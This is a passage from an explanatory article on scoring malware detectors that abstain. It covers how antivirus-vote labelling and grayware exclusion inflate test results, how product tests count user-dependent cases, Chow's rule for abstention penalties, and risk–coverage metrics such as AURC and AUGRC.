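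The policy works because the attacker gains nothing from an abstention. If the system instead released the programs on which the defender abstained, a malicious program would only have to appear just above −1, and nearly every one could make that change worthwhile. The defender's average loss would be about 0.5, twice what it was without abstention.

Abstention also becomes less useful as disguise gets easier. If moves of up to 3 are worthwhile and c is still 0.2, the best policy lowers the loss only from 0.50 to 0.30, and malicious programs change their appearance more on average than they would without abstention. If moves of more than 4 are worthwhile, any program can look like any other, and abstaining doesn't reduce the loss. Hiding the rule may not help much either, since *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out that people still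 try to game a classifier they can't see.

The model leaves out the changes that harmless developers have to make to their programs, and it uses one feature where real software has thousands. It also applies the same penalty to each abstention, no matter how many there are. In Alkarmi and colleagues' simulations, when disguises became easier, the defender's best response was to abstain on a wider range of cases. If the number of analysts were limited, the review queue would then grow until the system had to hold files longer or release some unreviewed.

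## Do test sets and product tests leave out hard cases too?

Researchers can remove hard cases before testing a detector. To score it, they need to know which files are malicious, and they often discard files they can't label with confidence. Suppose they discard the 800 hard files in the 10,000-file example for this reason. The detector's accuracy on the remaining files is 98.92% and its F1 is 93.3%, the same as when it abstained on the hard files, but its coverage and threat coverage are now both 100%. Full-set accuracy, which falls when a detector abstains, is also 98.92%, because no score calculated from the remaining files can account for the missing ones.

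### How antivirus votes become labels

Analysing hundreds of thousands of files by hand would take too long, so researchers often take their labels from the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal. They count a file as benign if no product flags it, and as malicious if the number of detections reaches a chosen threshold. They leave the files in between, often called grayware, out of the dataset.

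| Dataset | Detections needed to count as malicious | Files left out |
|---|---|---|
| APIGraph (Android) | 15 | 1 to 14 detections |
| EMBER2024 (six file formats) | 5, from unrelated products | Some detections, but fewer than 5 from unrelated products |
| Transcendent (Android) | 4 | 1 to 3 detections |
| Hypercube (Android), as Herzog and colleagues used it | 2 | 1 detection |

*DRMD* describes four detections as the standard threshold. Chow and colleagues found that in AndroZoo, a repository of more than 25 million Android apps, this threshold excludes over 56% of the apps that at least one product flags.

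The defence for discarding these files is that nobody knows whether they are malware. If only one product in 70 flags an app, the app may be new malware that the others have missed, or that one product may be wrong. Labelling all such apps as malware, or all as benign, would make some labels wrong, and a detector would then lose points for correct verdicts. Chow and colleagues recommend a threshold of two detections because earlier research found that labels need at least that many to be reasonably stable.

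But the excluded apps probably include many of the cases where a good detector would be most useful. New malware may have only one or two detections because most products don't recognise it yet. A harmless app that looks suspicious may also have one or two, because those products flagged it by mistake. With both kinds removed, the detector misses fewer threats and raises fewer false alarms in the test.

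Malware that no product flags is a different problem, because it stays in the dataset labelled "benign", so detecting it counts as a false alarm. Joyce and colleagues reduce this risk in EMBER2024 by labelling a file as benign only if every product still clears it at least 30 days after it first appeared.

### Are the files that products agree on easier?

The 10,000-file example above is a worst case, because a particular detector may correctly classify files that divide antivirus products. Li, Liu and colleagues tried to find out how much this kind of selection matters for tools that sort malware into families in *On Challenges in Evaluating Malware Clustering* (2010). For this task, the products have to agree on a file's family as well as on whether it is malicious.

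Another team ran six antivirus products on 14,212 malicious programs and kept the 2,658 on which a majority agreed. Its tool for sorting malware into families scored 0.956 on those programs. The score is higher when each group contains a single family and each family stays in a single group. Li and colleagues suspected that the 2,658 programs were easy to sort. They could not measure this directly, so they tried three plagiarism detectors, which look for copied code and take no account of how malware disguises itself. The detectors scored 0.943, 0.952 and 0.960, about as well as the specialised tool, which supported the suspicion.

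They then built a second dataset with a stricter rule:

1. They picked 5,121 programs at random from a public malware collection.
2. They kept the 3,841 that two separate analysis systems could both process.
3. They kept the 1,114 for which four antivirus products all named the same family.

The specialised tool scored 0.630 this time, and the two plagiarism detectors that could run on this data scored 0.613 and 0.609. These lower scores suggest that agreement is not enough to make programs easy.

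Part of the difference came from family size. Two families made up about three quarters of the first dataset, while the largest family in the second made up 14%. Large families make it easier to get a high score by luck. If eight programs belong to families of seven and one, any division into groups of seven and one puts at least seven eighths of them in the right place. With two families of four, a division into two groups of four can put as few as half in the right place. When Li and colleagues cut the two large families to 200 programs each, the specialised tool's score fell from 0.956 to 0.815.

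They call their study inconclusive on whether agreement among products selects easy programs, and that seems right. The second dataset shows that programs can be hard to sort even when every product agrees on them. But it doesn't show how hard the discarded programs were, because nobody had reliable labels to score them against.

Chow and colleagues came closer to an answer by lowering the threshold, which brings some of the disputed apps back. They imitated the way two Android datasets had been collected, kept the amount of malware per month the same and changed only the number of detections required. The table gives the results for HCC, the neural network from the earlier tests, as an average of its F1 over time:

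| Detections required | APIGraph, whole test period | APIGraph, last 18 months | Transcendent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.84 (original) | 0.84 (original) | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.46 (original) |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.45 |

On APIGraph, adding apps with only two or three detections lowered the score, with the largest drops in the later months. On Transcendent, the differences were within the variation between samples. The APIGraph score may have dropped because the added apps are harder to detect or because more of them have the wrong label. This experiment can't show which.

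### Why scores differ so much between datasets

Herzog and colleagues ran their main comparison on Hypercube, a recent dataset that follows Chow and colleagues' guidance, and repeated part of it on three older ones. With 400 newly labelled apps a month, these were the best F1 scores without abstention:

| Dataset | Best F1 |
|---|---|
| APIGraph | 92.9% |
| Transcendent | 89.9% |
| AndroZoo (a sample from the repository) | 84.5% |
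| Hypercube | 43.5% |

They ran only five of their methods on the older datasets. The best of those five reached 39.1% on Hypercube, so the gap is slightly larger when only those methods are compared. On Hypercube, every method's F1 also fell by 0.8 to 1.6 points a month, while F1 hardly changed on APIGraph and mostly rose on AndroZoo. A developer who tested only on the older data could conclude that monthly retraining had solved drift.

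Herzog and colleagues caution that the datasets cover different periods and were tested with different procedures. Chow and colleagues' results for HCC give a closer comparison, because they trained it on one period and tested it on the next without monthly retraining. HCC's average F1 was 0.91 on APIGraph, 0.72 on Transcendent and 0.46 on new samples collected with Hypercube's method. The newer data therefore looks much harder under both procedures.

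Excluding disputed apps can explain only part of the gap of more than 40 points between Hypercube and the older datasets. Lowering the threshold from 15 detections to 2 reduced HCC's score on APIGraph by 7 points.

Where the apps came from may matter more. Nearly all of APIGraph's benign apps were available on Google Play, but only about a tenth of its malware was. Most of the malware came from VirusShare, a malware collection. A detector can then score well by learning to recognise the source. Chow and colleagues tested this with apps from Google Play and from a group of other markets. When both classes came from Google Play, HCC's F1 was 0.813. When each class came from a different source, F1 rose to 0.936 or 0.910, depending on which source supplied the malware. When they swapped the sources of the two classes between training and testing, F1 fell to about 0.1.

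Such a dataset leaves out the hard comparison between a malicious app and a harmless app from the same shop. This can happen even if no individual app is missing, so counting the excluded files wouldn't reveal it.

### Tests that put the hard cases back

One remedy is to choose training and test files that make the test difficult. *Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?* (Patel, Lu and colleagues, 2023) did this because ordinary tests leave little room for improvement. If a detector already scores above 99%, researchers may need millions of files to tell whether a new version is better.

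They began with 184 common families of Windows malware and trained a simple neural network, MalConv, on one family at a time. They measured how much of every other family it caught, giving a 184-by-184 table of results. A random search of this table picked ten families for training and ten different ones for testing. For the hard version, the search looked for pairs in which a network trained on the first family would catch about 25% of the second. The targets for the medium and easy versions were 50% and 90%.

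Other detectors also found these tests harder:

| Detector | Ordinary test | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, with expert-designed features | 99.6% | 99.1% | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| Byte sequences | 94.9% | 79.5% | 66.1% | 58.5% |
| MalConv | 91.1% | 85.9% | 63.8% | 44.7% |
| MalConvGCT | 93.3% | 83.4% | 61.5% | 33.5% |

Patel and colleagues call these figures accuracy, but some may be the share of malware caught. Their test sets appear to be half benign, so an accuracy of 33% would be much worse than guessing.

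XGBoost's fall is the most useful result, because a much weaker detector had picked the families. This suggests that some families are hard to detect from examples of other families, whatever the method, and it avoids building a test around one detector's weaknesses. A test like this could show the improvement made by the engineer in the earlier example, who halved the error rate on hard malware but got no credit for it on the kept set. Researchers can't use it to estimate how a detector would perform for customers, because they chose the difficulty themselves.

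Training only on the malware families that help least in detecting others can make a test too hard to distinguish a better detector from a worse one. When Patel and colleagues trained MalConv on the ten least helpful families, it recognised those ten almost perfectly but called nearly everything else benign.

EMBER2024 takes its hard cases from real events instead. Its challenge set consists of 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal missed at first. Joyce and colleagues kept these files out of the ordinary training and test sets, along with near-duplicates from the same week.

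The classifier's low score on these files depended slightly on how rare they were in the test. Rarity doesn't affect another published measure, the chance that the classifier rates a random malicious file as more suspicious than a random benign one. That chance was 99.7% on the ordinary test and 95.4% on the challenge set, so the classifier ranked pairs in the wrong order about 15 times as often on the challenge set.

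Scoring the challenge set separately matters because a combined score would hide failures on it. If Joyce and colleagues had added the 6,315 files to the ordinary test set, those files would have made up about 2% of its malware. A detector could have missed all of them and lost only about two percentage points of recall.

Still, the challenge set contains only malware that at least five unrelated products had detected by the later scan. If a file was so well disguised that only three products ever flagged it, the labelling rule excluded it from the entire dataset.

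Chow and colleagues try to make the whole dataset more realistic. Their guidance for Android has five parts:

- Date each app by when the market published it. Attackers can easily change the date stored inside an app, and old malware often reappears.
- Repeat the test with different training years and report the average and the spread. On the Transcendent apps, Drebin's score was 0.63 when trained on 2016 and tested on 2017, but 0.80 a year later.
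- Take benign and malicious apps from the same market.
- Count an app as malicious from two detections.
- Use enough apps to represent the market, with about nine benign apps for each malicious one. Reducing the benign apps until malware made up 42% of the data raised HCC's score from 0.46 to 0.60, because there were fewer chances for a false alarm.

They examined 42 Android malware datasets and found that 40 broke at least three of these recommendations. Only seven used a threshold of two detections. Their own method uses random sampling, which may miss rare malware families, and they describe the treatment of grayware as an open problem.

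### How product tests count undecided cases

Customers are more likely to see the results of a product test than a research dataset. In a product test, a product can avoid a decision by asking the user whether to let a program run. AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Methodology* explains how one testing organisation handles this on Windows. The testers open a malicious web address on identical computers, each with a different security product, and let the malware run if nothing stops it. They then wait several minutes to give products that watch a program's behaviour time to react and undo any damage.

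If a product asks what to do, the testers always choose "Allow" or its equivalent. The case then has one of these results:

- "Blocked", if the product protects the computer anyway.
- "User-dependent", if the malware compromises the computer after the testers allow it.
- "Compromised", if the malware succeeds without the product having asked.

The testers don't count a computer as protected if malware is already running and the firewall only asks whether to block the malware's internet connection. AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test July-October 2024* (2024) uses the same rule for user decisions.

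The rates are calculated over all the malicious test cases, so a product can't remove a difficult case from the count by asking the user about it. AV-Comparatives (2026) charts false alarms alongside the results of 200 cases from February and March 2026. It labels each result as blocked, user-dependent or compromised, so readers can see how often each product left the decision to the user.

Suppose the detector from the 10,000-file example asked the user about its 800 hard files. On the 1,000 malicious files, its result would be 68.6% blocked, 30.0% user-dependent and 1.4% compromised. If it decided every file itself, it would block 80.6% and let 19.4% through. Combining the three results into one protection rate requires a choice about the user-dependent cases:

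| Treatment of user-dependent cases | Protection rate |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 98.0% |
| No credit | 68.6% |
| Half credit | 83.6% |
| Full credit | 98.6% |

The methodology page doesn't set the amount of credit for a user-dependent case. This detector would have blocked 40% of the hard malware by deciding for itself, so asking the user would improve its protection rate if a user-dependent case earned more than 40% of the credit for a blocked one.

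A product could then do well by asking the user about everything, unless the test also penalised unnecessary questions. AV-Comparatives runs a separate false-alarm test with about 1,000 popular web domains and about 100 common applications. It counts the harmless sites and programs that a product blocks, but its methodology doesn't specify what happens when a product only asks the user about one.

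Even a score that counts every test case leaves out threats the testers never collected. AV-Comparatives looks for malicious sites that are active and likely to affect ordinary users, which is sensible for a consumer test. It includes as many attacks on software vulnerabilities as it can find, but says major products usually cover these well, which may be one reason the scores look high. In its 2026 results, it warns that a score of 100% means only that a product blocked all the widespread malicious samples in that test.

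## What should an abstention cost in the score?

Giving half credit when a product asks the user to decide penalizes the product for not deciding. A tester can penalize any abstention this way, with a fixed penalty between zero and the full penalty for an error. The size of the penalty determines which files the detector should set aside. If it is too low, the detector can raise its score by avoiding hard cases, and if it is too high, by guessing.

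### Chow's rule

The idea goes back to Chow (1957), who worked on machines that read characters (and is not the Chow of the Android dataset study). Chow treated recognition as a statistical problem and gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings.

Call the costs of a correct verdict, a wrong verdict and an abstention w_c, w_e and w_r. If a verdict has a chance p of being wrong, giving it costs (1 − p)w_c + p·w_e on average, while abstaining costs w_r. Abstaining is at least as cheap when

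p ≥ (w_r − w_c) / (w_e − w_c).

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) relates Chow's threshold to this ratio. With the costs of 0, 1 and c that Cortes and colleagues use, the right-hand side is c. Because the total cost is a sum over files, choosing the lower-cost option for each file gives the lowest total.

With two classes, the detector calls a file malicious if its probability of being malicious is above 1 − c, calls it clean if the probability is below c, and abstains in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the detector doesn't need the exact probability, only which of these three ranges it falls in. If c is 0.2, for example, a file at 0.88 and a file at 0.96 are both called malicious.

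In the 10,000-file example, abstaining on the 800 hard files removes 330 errors and adds 800 charges. That pays if 800c is less than 330, or c is below 0.4125. The same division works for the files that the detector would set aside next:

| Files set aside | Errors removed | Errors removed per abstention |
|---|---|---|
| The 800 hard files | 330 | 0.4125 |
| The other 771 alarms | 85 | 0.110 |
| The other 8,429 "clean" verdicts | 14 | 0.002 |

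The last column shows the highest penalty for abstaining at which setting aside each group is worthwhile. At any penalty between 0.11 and 0.41, the detector should set aside the hard files and decide the rest. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes the general pattern, which Chow published in 1970. Each further rejection removes fewer errors than the one before, and the slope of the curve of errors against rejections equals the rejection threshold.

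The scores from the earlier sections correspond to different penalties for an abstention. A penalty of 1 gives full-set accuracy, and a penalty of 0 gives generalized risk. Kept-set accuracy has no fixed penalty. Its effective penalty is the detector's error rate on the files it keeps, which falls from 0.043 to 0.011 once the detector sets aside the hard files.

Real detectors gain less from abstaining than the one in the example. In the three-year Android test by Herzog and colleagues, setting aside the 400 least certain apps in a typical month removed about 84 errors with the best confidence score and 47 with the worst. If each error counts as 1, those abstentions improve the result only when the penalty for each is below 0.21 with the best score or 0.12 with the worst. Treating an error as equal to five reviews sets the penalty at 0.2, which barely justifies abstaining even with the best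 score.

### When a missed threat costs more than a false alarm

Suppose a missed threat is as bad as ten false alarms. On the 800 hard files, the detector misses 180 threats and raises 150 false alarms, a total loss equivalent to 1,950 false alarms, or 2.44 per file. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states a form of Chow's rule that covers errors of unequal severity, in which a model should abstain when the expected loss from its own verdict is at least c, the penalty for abstaining. By that rule, the detector should abstain on the hard files if the penalty is at most 2.44 per file.

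But a system that simply blocked all 800 would do far better than the detector:

| Treatment of the 800 hard files | Cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|
| Release them all | 3,000 |
| Follow the detector's verdicts | 1,950 |
| Block them all | 500 |
| Abstain, at a charge of 0.5 each | 400 |
| Abstain, at a charge of 1 each | 800 |
| Abstain, at a charge of 2 each | 1,600 |

Blocking carries a penalty of 0.625 per file, so abstaining is worthwhile only if its penalty is lower than that. An abstention penalty of 1 or 2 is lower than the penalty for using the detector's verdicts but higher than the penalty for blocking.

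The detector's verdicts incur high penalties because it treats missed malware and false alarms as equally bad. If a file has a chance q of being malicious, the average penalty is 10q for clearing it and 1 − q for blocking it. Blocking therefore has the lower penalty once q passes 1/11, or about 9%, and 37.5% of the hard files are malicious. If a detector still clears most of the hard files, its blocking threshold should be lowered before an analyst is brought in.

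The same calculation sets an upper limit on the penalty for abstaining. A file is most doubtful when q is exactly 1/11, where either verdict has an expected penalty of 10/11, or 0.91. Abstaining on a file can't be worth more than that, so a break-even penalty of 2.44 is a sign of bad verdicts.

Abstention therefore has to be compared with the best available verdict, because otherwise a developer can make it look valuable by leaving the detector's verdicts poor. This matters even when both kinds of error carry the same penalty. Releasing all 800 files causes 300 errors, while the detector makes 330, so the proper limit on the abstention penalty is 300/800, or 0.375, rather than 330/800, or 0.4125.

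### Counting the files in quarantine

A tester who doesn't want to choose a charge can report the number of abstentions beside the score. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, an extended account of the evaluation tool from Pendlebury and colleagues, compare ways of coping with drift by three quantities:

- Performance is the area under the curve of monthly F1 scores, scaled so that 1 is perfect.
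- Labelling cost is the number of test apps that people must label so that the detector can retrain.
- Quarantine cost is the number of apps that the detector rejects, each of which somebody must verify by hand.

They trained two detectors, Drebin and DeepDrebin, on Android apps from 2014 and tested them on about 200,000 apps from the next four years. These are some of the results, with Drebin's figure before DeepDrebin's:

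| Method | Labelling cost | Quarantine cost | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0 | 0 | 0.496 / 0.489 |
| Retrain each month on the least certain 1% | 1,993 | 0 | 0.632 / 0.651 |
| Abstain, using Transcendent | 0 | 29,391 / 35,127 | 0.537 / 0.613 |
| Abstain, with a tuned training set | 0 | 10,891 / 19,695 | 0.558 / 0.635 |

The last two rows show why the count is useful. Tuning raised the share of malware in the training data from about 10% to 55% for Drebin and to 20% for DeepDrebin. Drebin's score rose by only 0.02, but people had 18,500 fewer apps to check.

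The work of verifying quarantined apps could instead go into labelling apps for retraining. Labelling 1,993 apps for retraining raised Drebin's score more than quarantining 29,391 did, and the score after retraining covers every app, while the score after abstaining excludes the quarantined ones. Over the first two years, however, DeepDrebin scored higher when it abstained (0.779) than when it retrained on 1% of apps (0.660). A team could do both, since verifying a quarantined app also produces a label for retraining.

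A quarantine cost doesn't measure how many of the quarantined files are threats. The 800 hard files in the example have a quarantine cost of 800 whether they include 300 malicious files or none. Kan and colleagues deal with this by plotting the shares of malware and of benign apps that the detector rejects each month. They let the reader decide whether a higher score is worth a longer queue.

### Three measures of rejection

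Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, start from the difficulty that nobody may be able to design a cost function for each problem. They propose three measures, which give these results when the detector abstains on the 800 hard files:

- Non-rejected accuracy is another name for kept-set accuracy: 9,101 / 9,200, or 98.92%.
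- Classification quality counts the right verdicts that the detector gives and the wrong ones that it withholds, as a share of all files: (9,101 + 330) / 10,000, or 94.31%.
- Rejection quality takes the ratio of wrong to right verdicts among the files set aside and divides it by the same ratio for all files: (330/470) / (429/9,571), or 15.7.

Abstaining raises the first measure but lowers the second, which was 95.71% when the detector decided every case. *Robust hyperspectral image classification with rejection fields* (2015) explains that a classifier with a quality of Q makes as many correct decisions as one that never abstains and has an accuracy of Q. By that standard, abstaining lowers the detector's score by 1.4 points, because it withholds 470 correct verdicts but avoids only 330 errors.

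Classification quality implicitly treats an abstention as half as costly as an error. Condessa and colleagues show that, for a given classifier, the option with the higher classification quality is also the one with the lower total cost at that ratio. A company that can review a file for a fifth of the cost of an error would reach the opposite conclusion about the 800 files.

Rejection quality is above 1 exactly when abstaining raises accuracy on the files the detector keeps. A value of 15.7 means the detector is good at finding its own errors, but the measure has no upper limit. A detector that abstained on only one file, which it would have misclassified, would have an infinite rejection quality and still make the other 428 errors.

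Condessa and colleagues prove that non-rejected accuracy, classification quality and the share of files set aside are enough to recover the proportions of right and wrong verdicts in both the kept set and the set-aside set. All three measures treat a missed threat and a false alarm alike, though, so in security it helps to calculate them separately for each class:

| Classification quality | Decides everything | Abstains on the hard files |
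|---|---|---|
| 1,000 malicious files | 80.6% | 86.6% |
| 9,000 benign files | 97.4% | 95.2% |
| All files | 95.7% | 94.3% |

Abstaining improves decisions about malware but worsens decisions about benign files. The improvement doesn't show in the combined figure because there are nine times as many benign files.

These measures can also mislead anyone comparing two detectors. Suppose the engineer who halved the error rate on hard malware has a model that still abstains on the same 800 files. Its classification quality falls from 94.31% to 93.41%, and its rejection quality from 15.7 to 12.2, because more of the withheld verdicts would now have been right. Condessa and colleagues designed them to compare ways of abstaining with the same classifier. Traub and colleagues list both measures among those for choosing a single operating threshold.

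### Why the charge is hard to set

A penalty for abstaining is useful only if it is close to the actual cost of an abstention. Suppose a review costs 0.2 times as much as an error, and both kinds of error cost the same. If the penalty is only 0.05, the detector will set aside every alarm for review as well as the hard files, which raises the total cost from the equivalent of 259 errors to 328. If the penalty is 0.5, the detector will guess on every file, and the total cost will be 429.

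People will also disagree about how bad a missed threat is, and the ratio of ten to one is invented. In this example the disagreement matters less than one might expect:

| Cost of a missed threat, in false alarms | Highest worthwhile charge, compared with the detector's verdicts | Highest worthwhile charge, compared with the best of releasing, blocking or following the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.375 |
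| 2 | 0.64 | 0.625 |
| 10 | 2.44 | 0.625 |
| 100 | 22.69 | 0.625 |

If a missed threat costs at least as much as two false alarms, blocking is the best verdict on the hard files, and the cost of blocking depends only on the 500 harmless ones. A hospital and a software company could therefore disagree about whether a missed threat costs 10 or 100 times as much as a false alarm and still agree on the limit of 0.625 false alarms. They might well disagree about what a false alarm costs, since that depends on what the blocked file is for.

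The charge can differ between files for the same reason. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes it as c(x), a separate charge for each case x, and Cortes and colleagues also allow it to vary. Chow's rule still works, but it compares each file's chance of error with that file's own charge. Somebody then has to set many charges instead of one, and a developer could lower them for the kinds of file that are difficult for the detector.

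The penalty for an abstention must also include the mistakes reviewers make afterward. If reviewers miss 10% of the hard threats and each miss counts as ten false alarms, those 30 misses add the equivalent of 300 false alarms, or 0.375 for each of the 800 abstentions. Blocking the files instead would add 0.625 per file, so abstaining is better only if the review itself adds less than 0.25 per file.

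When the queue is too long for reviewers to finish, the cost of one abstention depends on how many others there are, and choosing the lower-cost option for each file separately no longer gives the lowest total. Suppose a review costs 0.2 of a false alarm, reviewers make no mistakes, and the system releases any file they don't reach. Reviewing all 800 hard files costs 160, compared with 500 for blocking them. But each file released without review costs 3.75 on average, so once 96 of the 800 go unreviewed, abstaining costs more than blocking them all. If the system instead blocks the files reviewers don't reach, each of those costs 0.625, and abstaining remains the better choice.

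Even a correct abstention penalty doesn't reward every improvement to a detector. The better model from the engineer's example would still make 240 errors on the 800 hard files, or 0.30 per file. If each error counts as 1 and each abstention as 0.2, the model should still abstain on those files, so it gets the same score as the old model. This is reasonable if having an analyst handle a file really is 0.2 times as bad as an error. Otherwise, the score again gives developers too little reason to study new malware.

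Chow's rule gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions only when the detector's estimated probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows this and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Another remedy is to use the detector's curve of true against false alarm rates to choose the two thresholds with the lowest total cost. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* reports that this has worked better than Chow's rule on real data. This method resembles Transcendent's search for the highest F1, except that it counts abstentions against the result.

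### Scoring without an agreed charge

If nobody can agree on the penalty for an abstention, a tester can publish the results for a range of penalties. Condessa and colleagues do this for a program that labels the pixels of an aerial image by type of land. For each share of pixels that the program might leave unlabeled, they plot the penalty at which the program would do better to label every pixel. A reader who knows roughly what penalty an abstention deserves can then look up whether abstaining is worthwhile.

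Their equations also let a reader calculate this charge for a published detector. It takes three figures: the accuracy when the detector decides everything (A₀), the kept-set accuracy (A₁) and the share of files set aside (r). Errors must all cost the same. The break-even charge is

1 − (A₀ − A₁(1 − r)) / r.

In the example, the formula gives 1 − (0.9571 − 0.9892 × 0.92) / 0.08, or about 0.41. Readers can't do this calculation if a vendor publishes only kept-set accuracy and coverage, because the formula also requires A₀.

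Some ways of abstaining can be compared without choosing a penalty for abstention. If two ways of abstaining with the same classifier set aside the same number of files, the one that leaves fewer errors is better, as long as all errors carry the same penalty. If they leave the same number of errors, the one that sets aside fewer files is better. Condessa and colleagues show that this holds for every abstention penalty between 0 and 1.

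A company usually knows how many files its analysts can examine in a day better than it knows what a missed threat costs, which is an argument for setting the number of abstentions by review capacity. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes one such method, the bounded-abstention model, which minimizes the cost of errors while keeping the share of cases it abstains on below a set limit. A cap also controls the review queue directly, if the company lowers it when analysts fall behind.

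A cap on abstentions still implicitly sets how likely an error must be to justify a review. If analysts can review 400 files and the detector sends them its 400 least certain, that threshold is the chance of error on the most certain of those files. If the chance is only 2%, the analysts' time might be better spent elsewhere, and the detector should leave some of its quota unused. A small score penalty for each abstention, on top of the cap, would encourage this.

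An overall cap also does not protect the malicious files, because there are few enough of them that the detector could set them all aside without exceeding it. The same paper describes a variant of bounded abstention that limits the rejection rate separately for each class. If the limit for malicious files were 10%, the detector could not set aside all 800 hard files, because they contain 30% of the malware. Checking that limit requires files whose true labels are known, so a company can enforce it in a test but can only estimate the rejection rate for each class on the files that arrive each day.

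## Which metrics judge the confidence ranking as a whole?

With a penalty or a cap, a detector is still scored at one threshold, which somebody has to choose. A tester can avoid that choice by scoring the detector at every threshold it could have used and averaging the results. In the 10,000-file example, raising the threshold lifted kept-set accuracy from 95.71% to 98.92% and then to 99.83%. All three figures are points on the same curve, so changing the threshold doesn't change the curve's average. A developer can improve the average only by changing the verdicts or the order in which the confidence score ranks them.

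### The risk–coverage curve

A tester draws the curve in four steps:

1. Make the detector give a verdict on every case, including those it would normally set aside.
2. Sort the verdicts from surest to least sure.
3. Calculate the error rate for the surest verdict alone, then for the two surest, and so on until every verdict is included.
4. Plot each error rate against the coverage at that point.

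The error rate in step 3 is the selective risk. Dividing the same errors by the number of all cases gives the generalized risk, which has a curve of its own. Suppose the detector in the example is surest about the easy files it calls clean, less sure about the easy files it calls malicious, and least sure about the hard files. These are three points on its curves:

| Files decided | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
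|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy files called clean | 84.3% | 14 | 0.17% | 0.14% |
| All easy files | 92% | 99 | 1.08% | 0.99% |
| All files | 100% | 429 | 4.29% | 4.29% |

The selective-risk curve can change sharply at low coverage, where a single error is a large share of the few verdicts counted, whereas each error changes generalized risk by the same small amount, wherever it falls in the confidence ranking.

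### Four summaries of the ranking

Let n be the number of cases and Eᵢ the number of errors among the i surest verdicts. Four common measures are:

- AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve, averages the selective risk: (1/n) × the sum of Eᵢ/i.
- Excess AURC subtracts the AURC that the same verdicts would have in the ideal order, with every right verdict above every wrong one.
- Failure AUROC is the chance that a random wrong verdict has a lower confidence than a random right one. It is 1 for the ideal order and 0.5 for a random one.
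- AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve, averages the generalized risk: (1/n) × the sum of Eᵢ/n.

Lower values are better for all of these metrics except failure AUROC. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv proposed AURC and excess AURC in 2018. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses the same sum for AURC and calls it a popular summary.

If a classifier gives ten verdicts and only the two least certain are wrong, the error rate is zero up to the eighth verdict, 1/9 over the first nine and 2/10 over all ten. AURC is the average of these ten rates, 0.031. AUGRC divides the number of errors by ten at every step, so the last two values are 0.1 and 0.2 and the average is 0.030.

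Now suppose the detector's surest verdict is wrong, along with its least sure. The error rate starts at 100%, falls to 50%, then 33%, and reaches 11% at the ninth verdict before rising to 20%. AURC is now 0.303, nearly ten times as high. Generalized risk is 0.1 for nine steps and 0.2 for the last, so AUGRC is 0.110, less than four times as high. Two more orders show where the measures disagree:

| Ranks of the wrong verdicts | Accuracy | AURC | Excess AURC | Failure AUROC | AUGRC |
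|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 10 | 80% | 0.031 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.030 |
| 1, 10 | 80% | 0.303 | 0.272 | 0.50 | 0.110 |
| 5, 6 | 80% | 0.149 | 0.118 | 0.50 | 0.110 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 70% | 0.259 | 0.194 | 0.43 | 0.180 |

These values are simple sums. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) instead joins the points of the generalized-risk curve with straight lines, which lowers AUGRC by the error rate divided by 2n. This gives the first two rows AUGRCs of 0.020 and 0.100. The difference is tiny in a test of 10,000 files, but in a small test it can change which of two detectors scores better, so papers that publish an AUGRC should state the method.

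AUGRC and AURC differ in how much weight they give confident errors. In a large test, an error's weight depends only on s, the share of verdicts made with more confidence. The weight is 1 − s in AUGRC and −ln(s) in AURC. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) uses the logarithmic form to compare AURC with the losses that developers train on.

| Share of verdicts surer than the error | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
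|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The two agree about doubtful errors and part ways near the top of the ranking, where AURC's weight has no upper limit.

### Credit for a better model

The engineer who halved the error rate on hard malware got no credit from kept-set accuracy or F1, because the hard files stayed below the threshold. Averages over the whole curve include those files. If errors are spread evenly within each of the three groups of files in the first table, the two models compare like this:

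| | Old model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| AURC × 1,000 | 4.07 | 3.70 |
| AUGRC × 1,000 | 3.14 | 2.78 |
| Excess AURC × 1,000 | 3.14 | 3.12 |
| Failure AUROC | 94.6% | 93.3% |

Raising the threshold changes none of these figures. The better model improves AURC and AUGRC by about a tenth, so a team that used either metric to choose which model to release would have a reason to study new malware.

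Excess AURC barely changes, because subtracting the ideal order's AURC removes nearly all the benefit of making fewer errors. Failure AUROC gets worse, because the better model makes fewer errors on the hard files, so a larger share of its errors are on files it was fairly sure about. Both measures are meant to judge the ranking, not the verdicts, so a developer who used either alone could reject a real improvement.

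### The objection to AURC

Traub and colleagues argue that AURC averages the wrong quantity. An average over all thresholds should describe the risk for any incoming case, before anybody knows whether the detector will decide it, so it should use generalized risk and not selective risk. They set five requirements for a measure of this kind:

1. It should respond both to the accuracy of the verdicts and to the quality of the ranking.
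2. It should improve whenever one of those improves and the other stays the same.
3. It should judge a ranking by how many swaps it would take to reach the ideal order.
4. It should work with any confidence score, including one that comes from outside the classifier.
5. It should work with other definitions of error than simply right or wrong.

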